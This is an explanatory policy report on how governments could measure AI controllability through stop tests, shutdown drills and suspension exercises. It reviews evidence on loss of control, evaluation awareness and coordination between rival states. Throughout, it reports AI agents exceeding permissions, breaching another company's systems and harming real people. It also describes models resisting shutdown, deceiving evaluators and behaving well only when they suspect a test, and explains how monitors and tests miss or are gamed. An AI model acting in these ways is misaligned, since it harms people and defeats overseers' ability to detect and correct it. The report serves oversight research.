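| Model behaviour | Does the model stop when told, stay within its permissions and report truthfully on its work? |
| Developer practice | What share of frontier models did outsiders test before release? How long does a shutdown take? How many incidents did developers report? |
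| State capacity | Does the government have expert staff, access to models and emergency plans? |

Measures of agents' behaviour come closest to capturing controllability. To test whether an agent stops when told, an evaluator gives it a long task, sends a stop command partway through and times the response. To test truthfulness, the evaluator compares the agent's account of its work with the logs. Evaluators can also count how often agents exceed their permissions, as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did when it recorded nineteen unsanctioned events.

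The institute also studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (UK AISI, 2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This matters for control because people can't stop misbehaviour they haven't noticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Drawing on British test results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

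Even a simple failure rate can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 tasks that tempt it to exceed its permissions. The agent refuses 60 of them and exceeds its permissions in ten of the other 40. Its failure rate is 10 percent of all tasks or 25 percent of the tasks it attempted, so a government would have to specify which figure it meant.

Failures can also go unnoticed. UK AISI used an automated monitor to count attempts by models to cheat in its tests, and warned that the counts were lower bounds because the monitor might miss some cases. A country with a worse monitor would report fewer failures and appear to have better control.

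OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, gives an unusually precise figure for a developer, describing a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company designed the system to stop output even if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect a problem, so if monitors took an hour to notice an agent's misbehaviour, the agent would have more than an hour to act. The figure covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, not its customer products, and halting output doesn't reverse anything an agent has already done.

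In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, examined eight AI developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It found that none had a public plan that put a numerical limit on the risk of control or alignment failure. xAI had numerical thresholds for a few critical risks, but no limit of this kind.

Spending is easier to report than controllability. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives one example, but a company could use that much compute on monitors that catch little. The EU's code requires reports of serious incidents, and the White House Accord requires outside audits. Both should produce more information about developers, but neither requires a published national figure.

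Counts of state activity have similar limits. UK AISI reported that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, but nobody can tell what share that is without knowing how many were released in the same period. Capacity can also fall without any change in staff or budget. After AI agents acted against real people during a cyber test, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

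### What the existing tests support

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examines how much tests of this kind reveal. The review covers eight properties that appear in theories of how a power-seeking AI system could escape human control. It includes 19 studies that tested for these properties and 25 separate assessments, because some studies covered more than one property.

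For each assessment, three of the researchers asked whether the test measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They rated each answer as reasonable, a reason for caution, or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. If any answer was insufficient, they classified the evidence as "speculative". Otherwise, they classified the property as "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on the result, if most ratings were cautious, and "highly" plausible or implausible if most were reasonable.

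They then combined the assessments for each property and checked how far stricter or more generous scoring would change the outcome.

| Property | Assessments | Judgement | Range with stricter or more generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
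| Goal misgeneralisation: learning the wrong goal in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in the way training scores it | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
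| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. It means tests have found signs of the property but have significant flaws. The most common flaw was artificial conditions, and none of the 19 studies received a "reasonable" rating for whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. For the most dangerous behaviours, researchers may never be able to run a realistic test responsibly.

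Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking demonstrations of danger. They still found the evidence weak, so this bias does not explain the main result. A more serious problem is that their judgement on goal misgeneralisation rests on one study, which they suspected had measured something else. Another is that the three sets of ratings were not fully independent, because the researchers also read lists of possible flaws written by AI models.

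The review is also less relevant to stopping an AI system than its title suggests. It excludes what the researchers call explicit control, meaning whether a system follows direct orders, so it would not cover an agent that ignores a typed "stop" because of a software fault. The closest property it covers is self-preservation, for which both studies used artificial crises that may have prompted the models to resist.

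The researchers advise governments to keep investing in the ability to evaluate models, without dismissing the risk of losing control or taking resources from risks with better evidence. They want more realistic tests, independent evaluators, monitoring after release and incident reports. They also recommend testing for deception by observing what a model does, because its answers to questions about itself may only repeat its training data. They warn regulators against requiring equally strong evidence for every risk. Loss of control has more complicated causes than most risks, so the evidence for it will tend to look weaker even when it is just as dangerous.

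### Contrary and newer evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, differs most clearly from the review by Uuk and colleagues on situational awareness. The review found that the evidence leaned against models having it, while the report found that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use and that capabilities relevant to loss of control had improved. The report still considered the overall evidence insufficient, and both assessments treat the seriousness of the risk as unsettled.

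Most of the disagreement probably comes from timing and definitions. The October review appeared later but covers only models available by mid-2025. Its definition of situational awareness is also broader, since it includes a model's knowledge of its own properties and inner workings. A model could describe itself poorly and still be good at recognizing when it is being tested.

Newer results on whether models can spot tests favour the international experts. In a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

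In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises an assessment of the incident by 40 experts on the panel, which the UN General Assembly established. According to the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, the agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to act on it and the opportunity to do so. Researchers had long warned about this combination, and it had now occurred outside the laboratory, in a real system.

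This weakens the objection that the evidence is all artificial, but one incident can't show how often such failures will happen. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a reason to assume that AI systems will stay controllable.

### What 300 clean tests show

Evaluators need repeated tests to estimate a failure rate, and even a perfect score does not prove that the rate is zero. If an agent obeys a stop command in all of 300 independent tests, it may still fail so rarely that the tests happened not to include a failure.

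If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians set this chance at 5 percent and solve for *p*, which gives about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a perfect score would occur less than one time in 20.

| Tests without a failure | 95 percent upper bound | Failures per million commands at that rate |
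|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10 percent | 100,000 |
| 100 | About 3 percent | 30,000 |
| 300 | About 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01 percent | 100 |

Passing all 300 tests shows only that an agent's failure rate is probably below 1 percent. That might be acceptable for an agent that books meeting rooms, but not for one that controls part of a power grid. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise that upper bound to about 1.6 percent.

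Computers can run thousands of stop tests at little expense, so a developer could reach the lower rows of the table. But the calculation assumes the tests are independent. If an evaluator made 300 tests by rewording 30 tasks, they might in the worst case count as only 30 independent tests, which would raise the bound from 1 percent to 10 percent.

Combining results from different models can also mislead. If ten models each pass 30 tests, the 300 passes suggest an average failure rate below 1 percent, but one of the models could still fail almost 10 percent of the time.

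### When the model suspects a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, an assumption undermined by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the worst case, a model would obey whenever it suspected a test, regardless of how it would behave otherwise. If it suspected a test in 96 percent of the 300 stop tests, only 12 tests would measure its normal behaviour. A perfect score on 12 tests gives an upper bound of about 22 percent on the failure rate.

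The actual loss of information is probably smaller. The 96 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes from an alignment evaluation, not a stop test, and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. The figure would also be more informative alongside the rate at which the model suspects a test during ordinary use. A model that suspected a test in 96 percent of tests and 95 percent of real tasks could hardly tell them apart, but if the second figure were only 5 percent, it would have a much better opportunity to behave well only when watched.

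Some evaluators already treat this as a reason to distrust good results. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the research agenda described earlier, cites tests of Claude 4.6 by the evaluation company Apollo Research. The model expressed awareness of being evaluated so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. The agenda suggests removing the clues that reveal a test and making tests harder to game.

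An indicator based on tests is more useful as a warning than as a guarantee, because bad results are more reliable than good ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the British incident in which a model acted against real people. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that the people were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model believes the setting is simulated.

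### When the model changes

A test result also applies only to the system that evaluators tested. If a developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or lets it work for longer, 300 clean tests of the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. The Singapore agenda recommends that evaluation reports state the system version, its environment and the assumptions that connect the test to real risk. Without these details, a yearly national average could describe models that nobody uses any more.

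Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent had a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding its permissions at each step, and the steps were independent, its chance of doing so at least once would be about 1 percent in a ten-step test and about 63 percent over 1,000 steps.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations.

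### Three draft indicators

A strategy could adopt one indicator of each kind. These drafts are invented, but each has a quantity that a government could track:

- **Stop test:** "Each year the AI safety institute will publish the share of the country's 50 most widely used AI agents that stopped within ten seconds in all of at least 300 tests."
- **Shutdown drill:** "Each year the institute will publish the longest time that any frontier developer took, in an unannounced drill, to go from the first alert to halting every copy of a model it runs."
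- **Suspension exercise:** "Each year the government will publish the share of essential services using AI agents that suspended them for a day, on a date auditors chose, and kept operating."

| Draft | Validity | Comparability between countries | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop test | Good for ordinary faults, poor for a model that behaves differently when tested | Good only if countries share tests and versions | High if developers know the tests |
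| Shutdown drill | Good for copies the developer runs, poor for copies elsewhere | Good between developers, but of limited use between countries | Moderate |
| Suspension exercise | Good for a country's ability to manage without its agents | Poor without a common list of services | Moderate |

The suspension exercise replaces a simpler measure, such as the number of experts a government employs, because it measures people's power over the systems they use. An indicator of controllability has to measure that power, and staff numbers are only an input. Any of the three indicators could become a target if a government added a value and a date, such as 95 percent of services by 2030.

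### Do the drafts measure control?

The stop test would detect faults like the one in Summer Yue's agent, provided some of the tests ran long enough for the software to condense its earlier instructions. It would be much weaker evidence about a model that resisted shutdown strategically, because such a model might comply when it suspected a test. The institute should therefore publish, alongside each model's score, how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested.

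Scores on the stop test could also rise simply because models had become better at following instructions. That would be a real improvement in everyday control, but it would not show that the models accepted correction when it conflicted with a goal. Uuk and colleagues cite research showing that many safety benchmarks closely track general capability, so developers can present a more capable model as a safer one.

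The shutdown drill includes the time before a decision to intervene, which OpenAI's 35-second figure excludes. It can't cover models with downloadable weights once other people run them. It also depends on developers' cooperation or a legal power to require the drill. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, although its work could later inform formal standards.

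A government could more easily count the developers that had written a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A weak argument would also count as much as a strong one, whereas a drill would at least show whether the shutdown worked.

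A government could carry out the suspension exercise without access to a developer or a specialist laboratory. For example, a health ministry in a country that imports all its AI could learn whether its hospitals can still order medicines by hand. But the exercise doesn't measure how a model behaves, and it can't protect a country from agents running elsewhere.

### Could countries compare their results?

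Two countries could get different stop-test results for the same model because they used different tasks, languages or time limits. Shared methods would reduce this problem. In May and June 2026, UK AISI announced an agreement with Australia's institute to collaborate on evaluation best practices and a joint statement with Germany on managing AI risks. Secrecy makes results harder to compare. For example, other governments could not copy the tests in the White House's unpublished review framework, which *AISN #79* discusses (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

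The institutes also have different priorities. Uuk and colleagues note that South Korea's includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American centre focuses mainly on subjects such as cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Each could therefore report the share of models it had tested while testing for different things.

The shutdown drill has the opposite problem. Its results, measured in seconds, are comparable internationally, but the same few developers serve most countries, so their governments would all publish nearly the same number. They could all use a result from one trusted evaluator, though they would learn more from it about the companies than about any national policy.

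Suspension exercises would reveal differences between governments, but the pass rate alone could mislead. A country where only two essential services used agents could more easily score 100 percent than one where 200 did. Governments would need to publish the number of essential services that use agents as well as the pass rate.

### How easily could people game them?

Uuk and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people try to score well on it. If an institute published its stop tests, developers could train agents to pass them without making the agents more reliable elsewhere. But if it kept the tests secret, other countries could not repeat them. A group of institutes could ease this conflict by sharing a private collection of tasks and replacing some of them every year.

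A developer could also make an agent stop too readily. An agent that halted whenever anyone typed "stop" would get a perfect score, but a stranger could disable it by putting the word in an email. The tests should therefore include stop commands that the agent should ignore because they come from people without authority.

A company that expected a shutdown drill could put its best engineers on duty, or it could argue that the first sign of trouble did not count as an alert. An outside evaluator could prevent both by choosing the time of the drill and triggering the alert. Publishing the longest shutdown time instead of the average would stop a company from hiding one very slow shutdown among many fast ones.

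A hospital could make its suspension exercise easier by switching off an unimportant agent, or by having another company's agent do the same work. Auditors should choose both the agent and the date, and check that staff can do the agent's work. They would also need to protect patients, perhaps by keeping the agent ready to restart. A hospital that had to restart the agent before the day ended would fail the exercise, but its managers would have found the weakness before a real emergency.

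## Why do most strategies leave it out, and does the omission matter?

Most national AI strategies probably leave out controllability because officials wrote them as economic plans and chose measures they already had figures for. The age of the documents, doubts about the risk and a lack of influence over developers explain less of the omission. It is unclear whether a published target would have changed much. French spending departed widely from the government's plan, and Canadian evaluators did not ask about safety.

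Governments rarely explain why they left a subject out, so the evidence for each explanation is indirect.

### Economic plans, with safety elsewhere

A government that treats its strategy as a plan for growth has little reason to include shutdown tests. Britain, with its specialist institute, and the EU, with its AI Act, fit this explanation well.

But strategies are not purely economic, since nearly all of them promise ethical use of AI even though governments also cover ethics in laws and guidelines. Other policy documents rarely contain a national measure of control either. The EU's code of practice, for example, produces no figure for Europe as a whole. A division of labour within government can explain why a strategy doesn't discuss control, but not why hardly any other part of government publishes a number for it.

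### Strategies before and after 2023

Most of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read date from before 2023, and governments writing then could easily miss later developments in AI. For example, France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, reports in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the French government announced the second phase of its strategy in November 2021 without anticipating generative AI, and later had to move money to it.

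If age were the main reason, governments that revised their strategies after 2022 should have added something about control. Three countries allow a comparison.

| Country | Before 2023 | Since 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2021: commitment on misaligned AGI | 2025: commitment on safety research in general | Less specific |
| Canada | 2021: no safety pillar | 2026: commitment on safety testing in general | More on safety, but loss of control still unnamed |
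| China | 2017: mention at most | 2025: mention at most | None |

The earlier Canadian entry comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025). It lists commercialisation, standards, and talent and research as the three pillars of the phase that began in 2021.

Only Canada moved in the direction that this explanation predicts, and none of the three countries added a measure of control. Three countries are a small sample, however, and the 2023 dividing line separates strategies written before and after the release of ChatGPT, whereas AI agents came into wide use later. Of the three newer documents, only Canada's appeared after Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails in February 2026, and it came out a month before Britain's AI Security Institute described agents acting against real people.

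In its list of outcomes, the Government of Canada promises every post-secondary student access to "trusted AI agents", but the list includes no standard for what counts as trusted. The government knew about agents, so in this case at least, the technology's novelty can't explain the missing measure.

### Counting what is easy to count

Canada has data on business adoption and AI training, but nobody keeps similar records of agents that ignore a command to stop. Its target for business adoption starts from a figure that Statistics Canada already collected. The three national AI institutes know how many people they train because they run the courses, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada reports between 37,000 and 47,000 participants a year.

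Starting a measure of controllability would not cost much. Statistics Canada could ask businesses that use AI whether any system had carried on after someone told it to stop. The answers would probably understate the problem, because they would depend on what managers had noticed, but they would give the government a starting point. Convenience therefore explains the omission better in a first strategy than in a second or third.

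Governments also publish figures on subjects they care about, even without good data. The Cour des comptes found that French officials had great difficulty reconstructing what the state had spent on the first phase of its strategy. Their announcements about private funding changed over time and were not based on a rigorous method.

### The argument that the risk is speculative

Some officials may leave out loss of control because they doubt that it will happen. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of academic papers on AI that escapes human control, makes the fullest recent case for doubt. The researchers searched two large databases on 27 September 2024 and found 233 results. They removed duplicates and papers on other subjects, and at least two researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

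They found three main weaknesses:

- **Definitions:** Many papers present AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable number link loss of control to mental states such as consciousness. Authors tend to assume that machines will acquire these states without showing how. They also leave AGI poorly defined.
- **Forecasts:** Many authors calculate probabilities for events that nobody can test. One paper, for instance, suggests that progress in language agents could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. The reviewers think such numbers make speculation look precise.
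- **Missing conditions:** Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, money and politics on which AI depends. Most treat steady growth in AI's abilities as a given.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. They argue that attention is limited, so focusing on a distant catastrophe leaves less of it for harms such as the concentration of power in large technology companies. They want regulators to look at how people are building AI into society now.

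At least some legislators hold a similar view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords considered fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract from more immediate issues. But the committee also thought that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. Even someone who thinks the danger unlikely therefore has a reason to develop an indicator. Other politicians have taken the risk more seriously, including the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a 2023 speech.

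The review is good evidence that many academic papers on the subject are poorly argued, but weaker evidence about the risk itself, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The search could easily have missed experiments on whether systems obey commands, because its terms included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", but not "loss of control" or "shutdown". The reviewers acknowledge that their two databases do not cover every publication or, apparently, every scientific view.

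### Does concern about the future crowd out the present?

The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI's existential risks, some read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and others read no headlines. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

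The headlines about existential risks made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in a larger experiment.

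These participants were members of the public, and a ministry with a fixed budget might behave differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds no good evidence that concern about catastrophic risk has greatly distracted politicians from present harms. It cites California's governor, who signed several laws on present problems such as deepfakes while vetoing a bill focused on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. The researchers accept that some trade-offs are possible, since removing bias from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe. Uuk works for the Future of Life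 Institute, though he also led the sceptical October 2026 review of the test evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more broadly that short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between the two all deserve attention.

The agent incidents of 2026 have made the choice between present and future risks less clear. An unauthorised break-in is a present harm by any reasonable definition. Explaining the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models doesn't require assuming that AI is conscious or has suddenly become superintelligent, so the main criticisms in the review by Bareis and colleagues do not apply. The incidents don't confirm forecasts of extinction, because none of them shows that people have permanently lost control, but they make it much harder for an official to dismiss every failure of control as speculation.

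A government could accept the whole review and still measure control. The reviewers want more attention to infrastructure and dependence, and a test of whether a hospital can work for a day without its AI agents would measure that dependence.

### Countries without frontier developers

A government may also leave out control because it believes it can do nothing about it. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent. Only 32 countries have data centres built specifically for AI. Even a rich importer, the United Arab Emirates, had to accept export controls and limits on its work with China to get secure access to advanced American computing power.

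However, the paper identifies ways for other countries to gain influence. They can pool their demand for AI and make it known, which gives providers a reason to compete for their business. They can build systems that work with several suppliers' products, which makes it easier to switch suppliers. Or they can become indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Song and colleagues propose these steps mainly as ways to secure access to AI, but the same bargaining power would help a country that asked developers for their shutdown times.

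If powerlessness were the main reason for the omission, the American and Chinese strategies should include measures of control, because those two countries have the most influence. Neither does, and this is the strongest evidence against the explanation.

### Does money follow the plan?

Whether the omission matters depends partly on what a target would change. One view is that ministries work towards the results they have promised to publish. If a finance ministry asks every year how many firms have adopted AI, officials will put more staff and money into adoption and less into work that nobody counts.

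France offers a partial test. Its audit court compared planned spending on each part of the national strategy from 2018 to 2022 with the amounts finally committed. The committed amounts are approximate because officials had not kept complete records.

| Priority | Planned, € million | Committed, € million |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
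| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Research received about a third more than planned, while the economy received less than a third of its planned amount. Higher education received nothing, despite having a published figure. Ethical oversight of AI was one of the strategy's four main themes when President Macron announced it in 2018, but it has no separate line in the court's table.

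The second phase departed further from its plan. Its main aim was to spread AI through the economy, but programmes to help businesses adopt it remained very modest. The state planned to spend €1.1 billion from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced, and had used only 35 percent of the money by the end of June 2025. Generative AI, which was not in the original plan, also received funding.

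In Canada, too, a new technology led to funding that the national strategy had not secured. The strategy's second phase included $40 million for computing power and a timetable, but several milestones slipped by one to two years. The government then promised $2 billion in its 2024 budget, 50 times as much, because demand was growing, especially from large language models.

This only weakly supports the idea that budgets follow targets, because most of the French figures were spending plans rather than targets for results, and neither evaluation could compare the country with one that had set no targets. Britain's AI Security Institute also shows that a subject can receive funding without a target.

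What a strategy measures may have more influence on what governments later examine. The Canadian evaluators worked from 11 questions on subjects such as collaboration, investment, training and competitiveness, none of which concerned safety. They also left out the $8.6 million standards pillar because a state-owned corporation ran it. If the strategy had included an indicator of controllability, the evaluators would have had a reason to ask whether controllability had improved.

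### When a number gives false assurance

The opposing view is that a poor indicator can be worse than none. Canada's AI institutes had a target for 50 to 70 percent of their trainees to gain new skills or knowledge. In the two years with published results, every institute exceeded the target, scoring between 82 and 96 percent, while the number of participants fell from 46,621 to 37,120. Small and medium-sized firms also wanted more training and services than the institutes could provide.

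A target for stopping AI agents could have the same flaw. Suppose a government wanted 70 percent of agents to obey a stop command when 90 percent already did. Ministers could announce success every year without anyone fixing the other 10 percent. They might also cite the result as a reason to put more agents in hospitals, where a failure would do more damage. Without an official figure, a hospital might at least test an agent before buying it.

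This is a good argument against setting an easy target, but a weaker one against measuring control at all. A government could publish an indicator for several years before choosing a target, and describe the worst failures alongside the average. It would also need to decide who must act on a bad result. More than 20 organisations helped steer or carry out the first phase of France's strategy, and the Cour des comptes found that their roles were not always clearly defined. In such an arrangement, a ministry could publish an alarming figure and every organisation could reasonably expect another to deal with it.

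## What do these choices reveal about the prospects for coordinating on safety?

Rival governments have agreed to discuss control of AI and to warn each other when something goes wrong. But they have no common measure of control, so none could easily show that another had broken a promise to maintain it. Aiming to lead in AI makes agreement harder, because it can give a state a reason to race even when racing leaves everyone worse off. Published strategies give a fair idea of what governments will compete for but little idea of what they will discuss.

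### When being ahead has a value

In a simple model, two states each choose whether to race to develop AI or to go slowly. A state that races produces 4 units of output, and a state that goes slowly produces 3. Racing also creates risks, such as accidents with poorly tested systems. Because these risks cross borders, each state that races does 1.5 units of harm to itself and 1.5 to the other state.

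If both states go slowly, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, and the other gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If both race, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. Each state therefore does better by going slowly, whether the other goes slowly (3 instead of 2.5) or races (1.5 instead of 1), so they don't need a treaty.

Now suppose that both governments want to lead. Each values being ahead at 2 and counts being behind as a loss of 2.

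| What the states do | Rank has no value | Rank matters |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | Racer 2.5, slower state 1.5 | Racer 4.5, slower state −0.5 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

Racing is now the better choice whatever the other state does. It yields 4.5 instead of 3 if the other state holds back, and 1 instead of −0.5 if the other state races. Both states therefore race and end with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Neither gets the prize, because they tie. The technology and its risks are the same as before, and only the governments' goals have changed.

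With these numbers, any value of being ahead above 0.5 is enough to start a race, so it doesn't have to be as high as 2. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read, 59 include a leadership goal, but many of those governments want to lead only a region or a field. The example therefore fits the United States and China much better than it fits Kenya.

### What the example leaves out

The result depends on invented numbers. If each racer caused harm of only 0.8, a lone racer would get 3.2 and its slower rival 2.2, while two racers would get 2.4 each. Both states would then race even if neither cared about rank, and both would again do worse than if both had gone slowly. A government that thinks the risk is small may therefore race even if it doesn't want to lead. Real governments don't know how much harm racing would cause, and they disagree about it.

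The example also treats each state as a single decision-maker. In practice, companies do most of the racing, and a government that wanted to go slowly might have to force them to slow down. A third state could race while the first two held back. The example assumes, too, that everyone can see who is ahead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) include how to measure an American lead among their open research questions. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier development, and they rate the risks of war and loss of control as high if the United States races for dominance.

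Racing might not increase a state's output. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) disputes the idea of an AI arms race with China and argues that it encourages Americans to accept military AI that traditional safety engineering would reject. Unreliable systems could leave the armed forces weaker. In that case, the racing state's output would be lower than 4, and it could take on all the risk for no gain.

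### What a common measure adds to an agreement

In the version where rank matters, each state gains by racing while the other goes slowly, so neither has much reason to trust a promise it can't check. New START, the nuclear arms treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, shows how a common measure can help. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year to verify the other's figures. If inspectors had found extra warheads, their government could have responded.

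The measure was not especially accurate, because the treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead although a bomber can carry many more. It was still useful because both governments counted the same way, so they could agree on the total even if they disagreed about whether the rule was sensible.

Two governments that promise to keep AI "under human control" have not agreed on what would break that promise. One might require a person to approve important decisions and the other might require a stop button, and both could say they had kept their word. If they instead agreed that every frontier developer must complete a shutdown drill within ten minutes, on a date the other side's inspectors choose, both would have to count a 40-minute shutdown as a breach.

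Cooperation also depends on how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose the two states that care about rank repeat their choice every year for ten years, and each will race from then on if it discovers the other racing. If both go slowly for the whole decade, each gets 30. If one cheats from the start and the other finds out after a year, the cheater gets 4.5 in the first year and 1 in each of the next nine, for a total of 13.5. If it can hide its cheating for six years, it gets 31, which is more than it would get by going slowly. A state also gains by cheating in the final year, when the other has no time to respond, so an agreement with a fixed end date is weaker.

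Violations of an agreement are harder to detect for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but a developer can copy a model to another data centre, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. An inspector who learned enough to check a rival's model might also learn how to build one. Barnett and Scher want governments to develop the means to monitor frontier AI and enforce limits on it before deciding whether to halt its development. Several of their research questions concern the specialised chips that AI needs, which are easier to count than models.

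Governments would also have to decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West describe how Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide how much of it to tolerate. International bodies have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own instead.

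Even a good measure won't keep an agreement in force once a government no longer wants it. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### The wording of four summit statements

Governments have issued statements at four AI summits since 2023, and none sets a figure for control. The wording on control was most specific at the second summit, in Seoul.

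| Summit | Who endorsed the statement | What it said about control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | It warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | It named AI that might "evade human oversight", including by copying itself without permission. |
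| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | It called for safe and trustworthy AI, without naming loss of control. |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Its closest theme was secure and trusted AI. |

The Paris total comes from The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The New Delhi total of 88 includes organisations, as News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) makes clear, though some reports describe it as 88 countries. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the total at 91.

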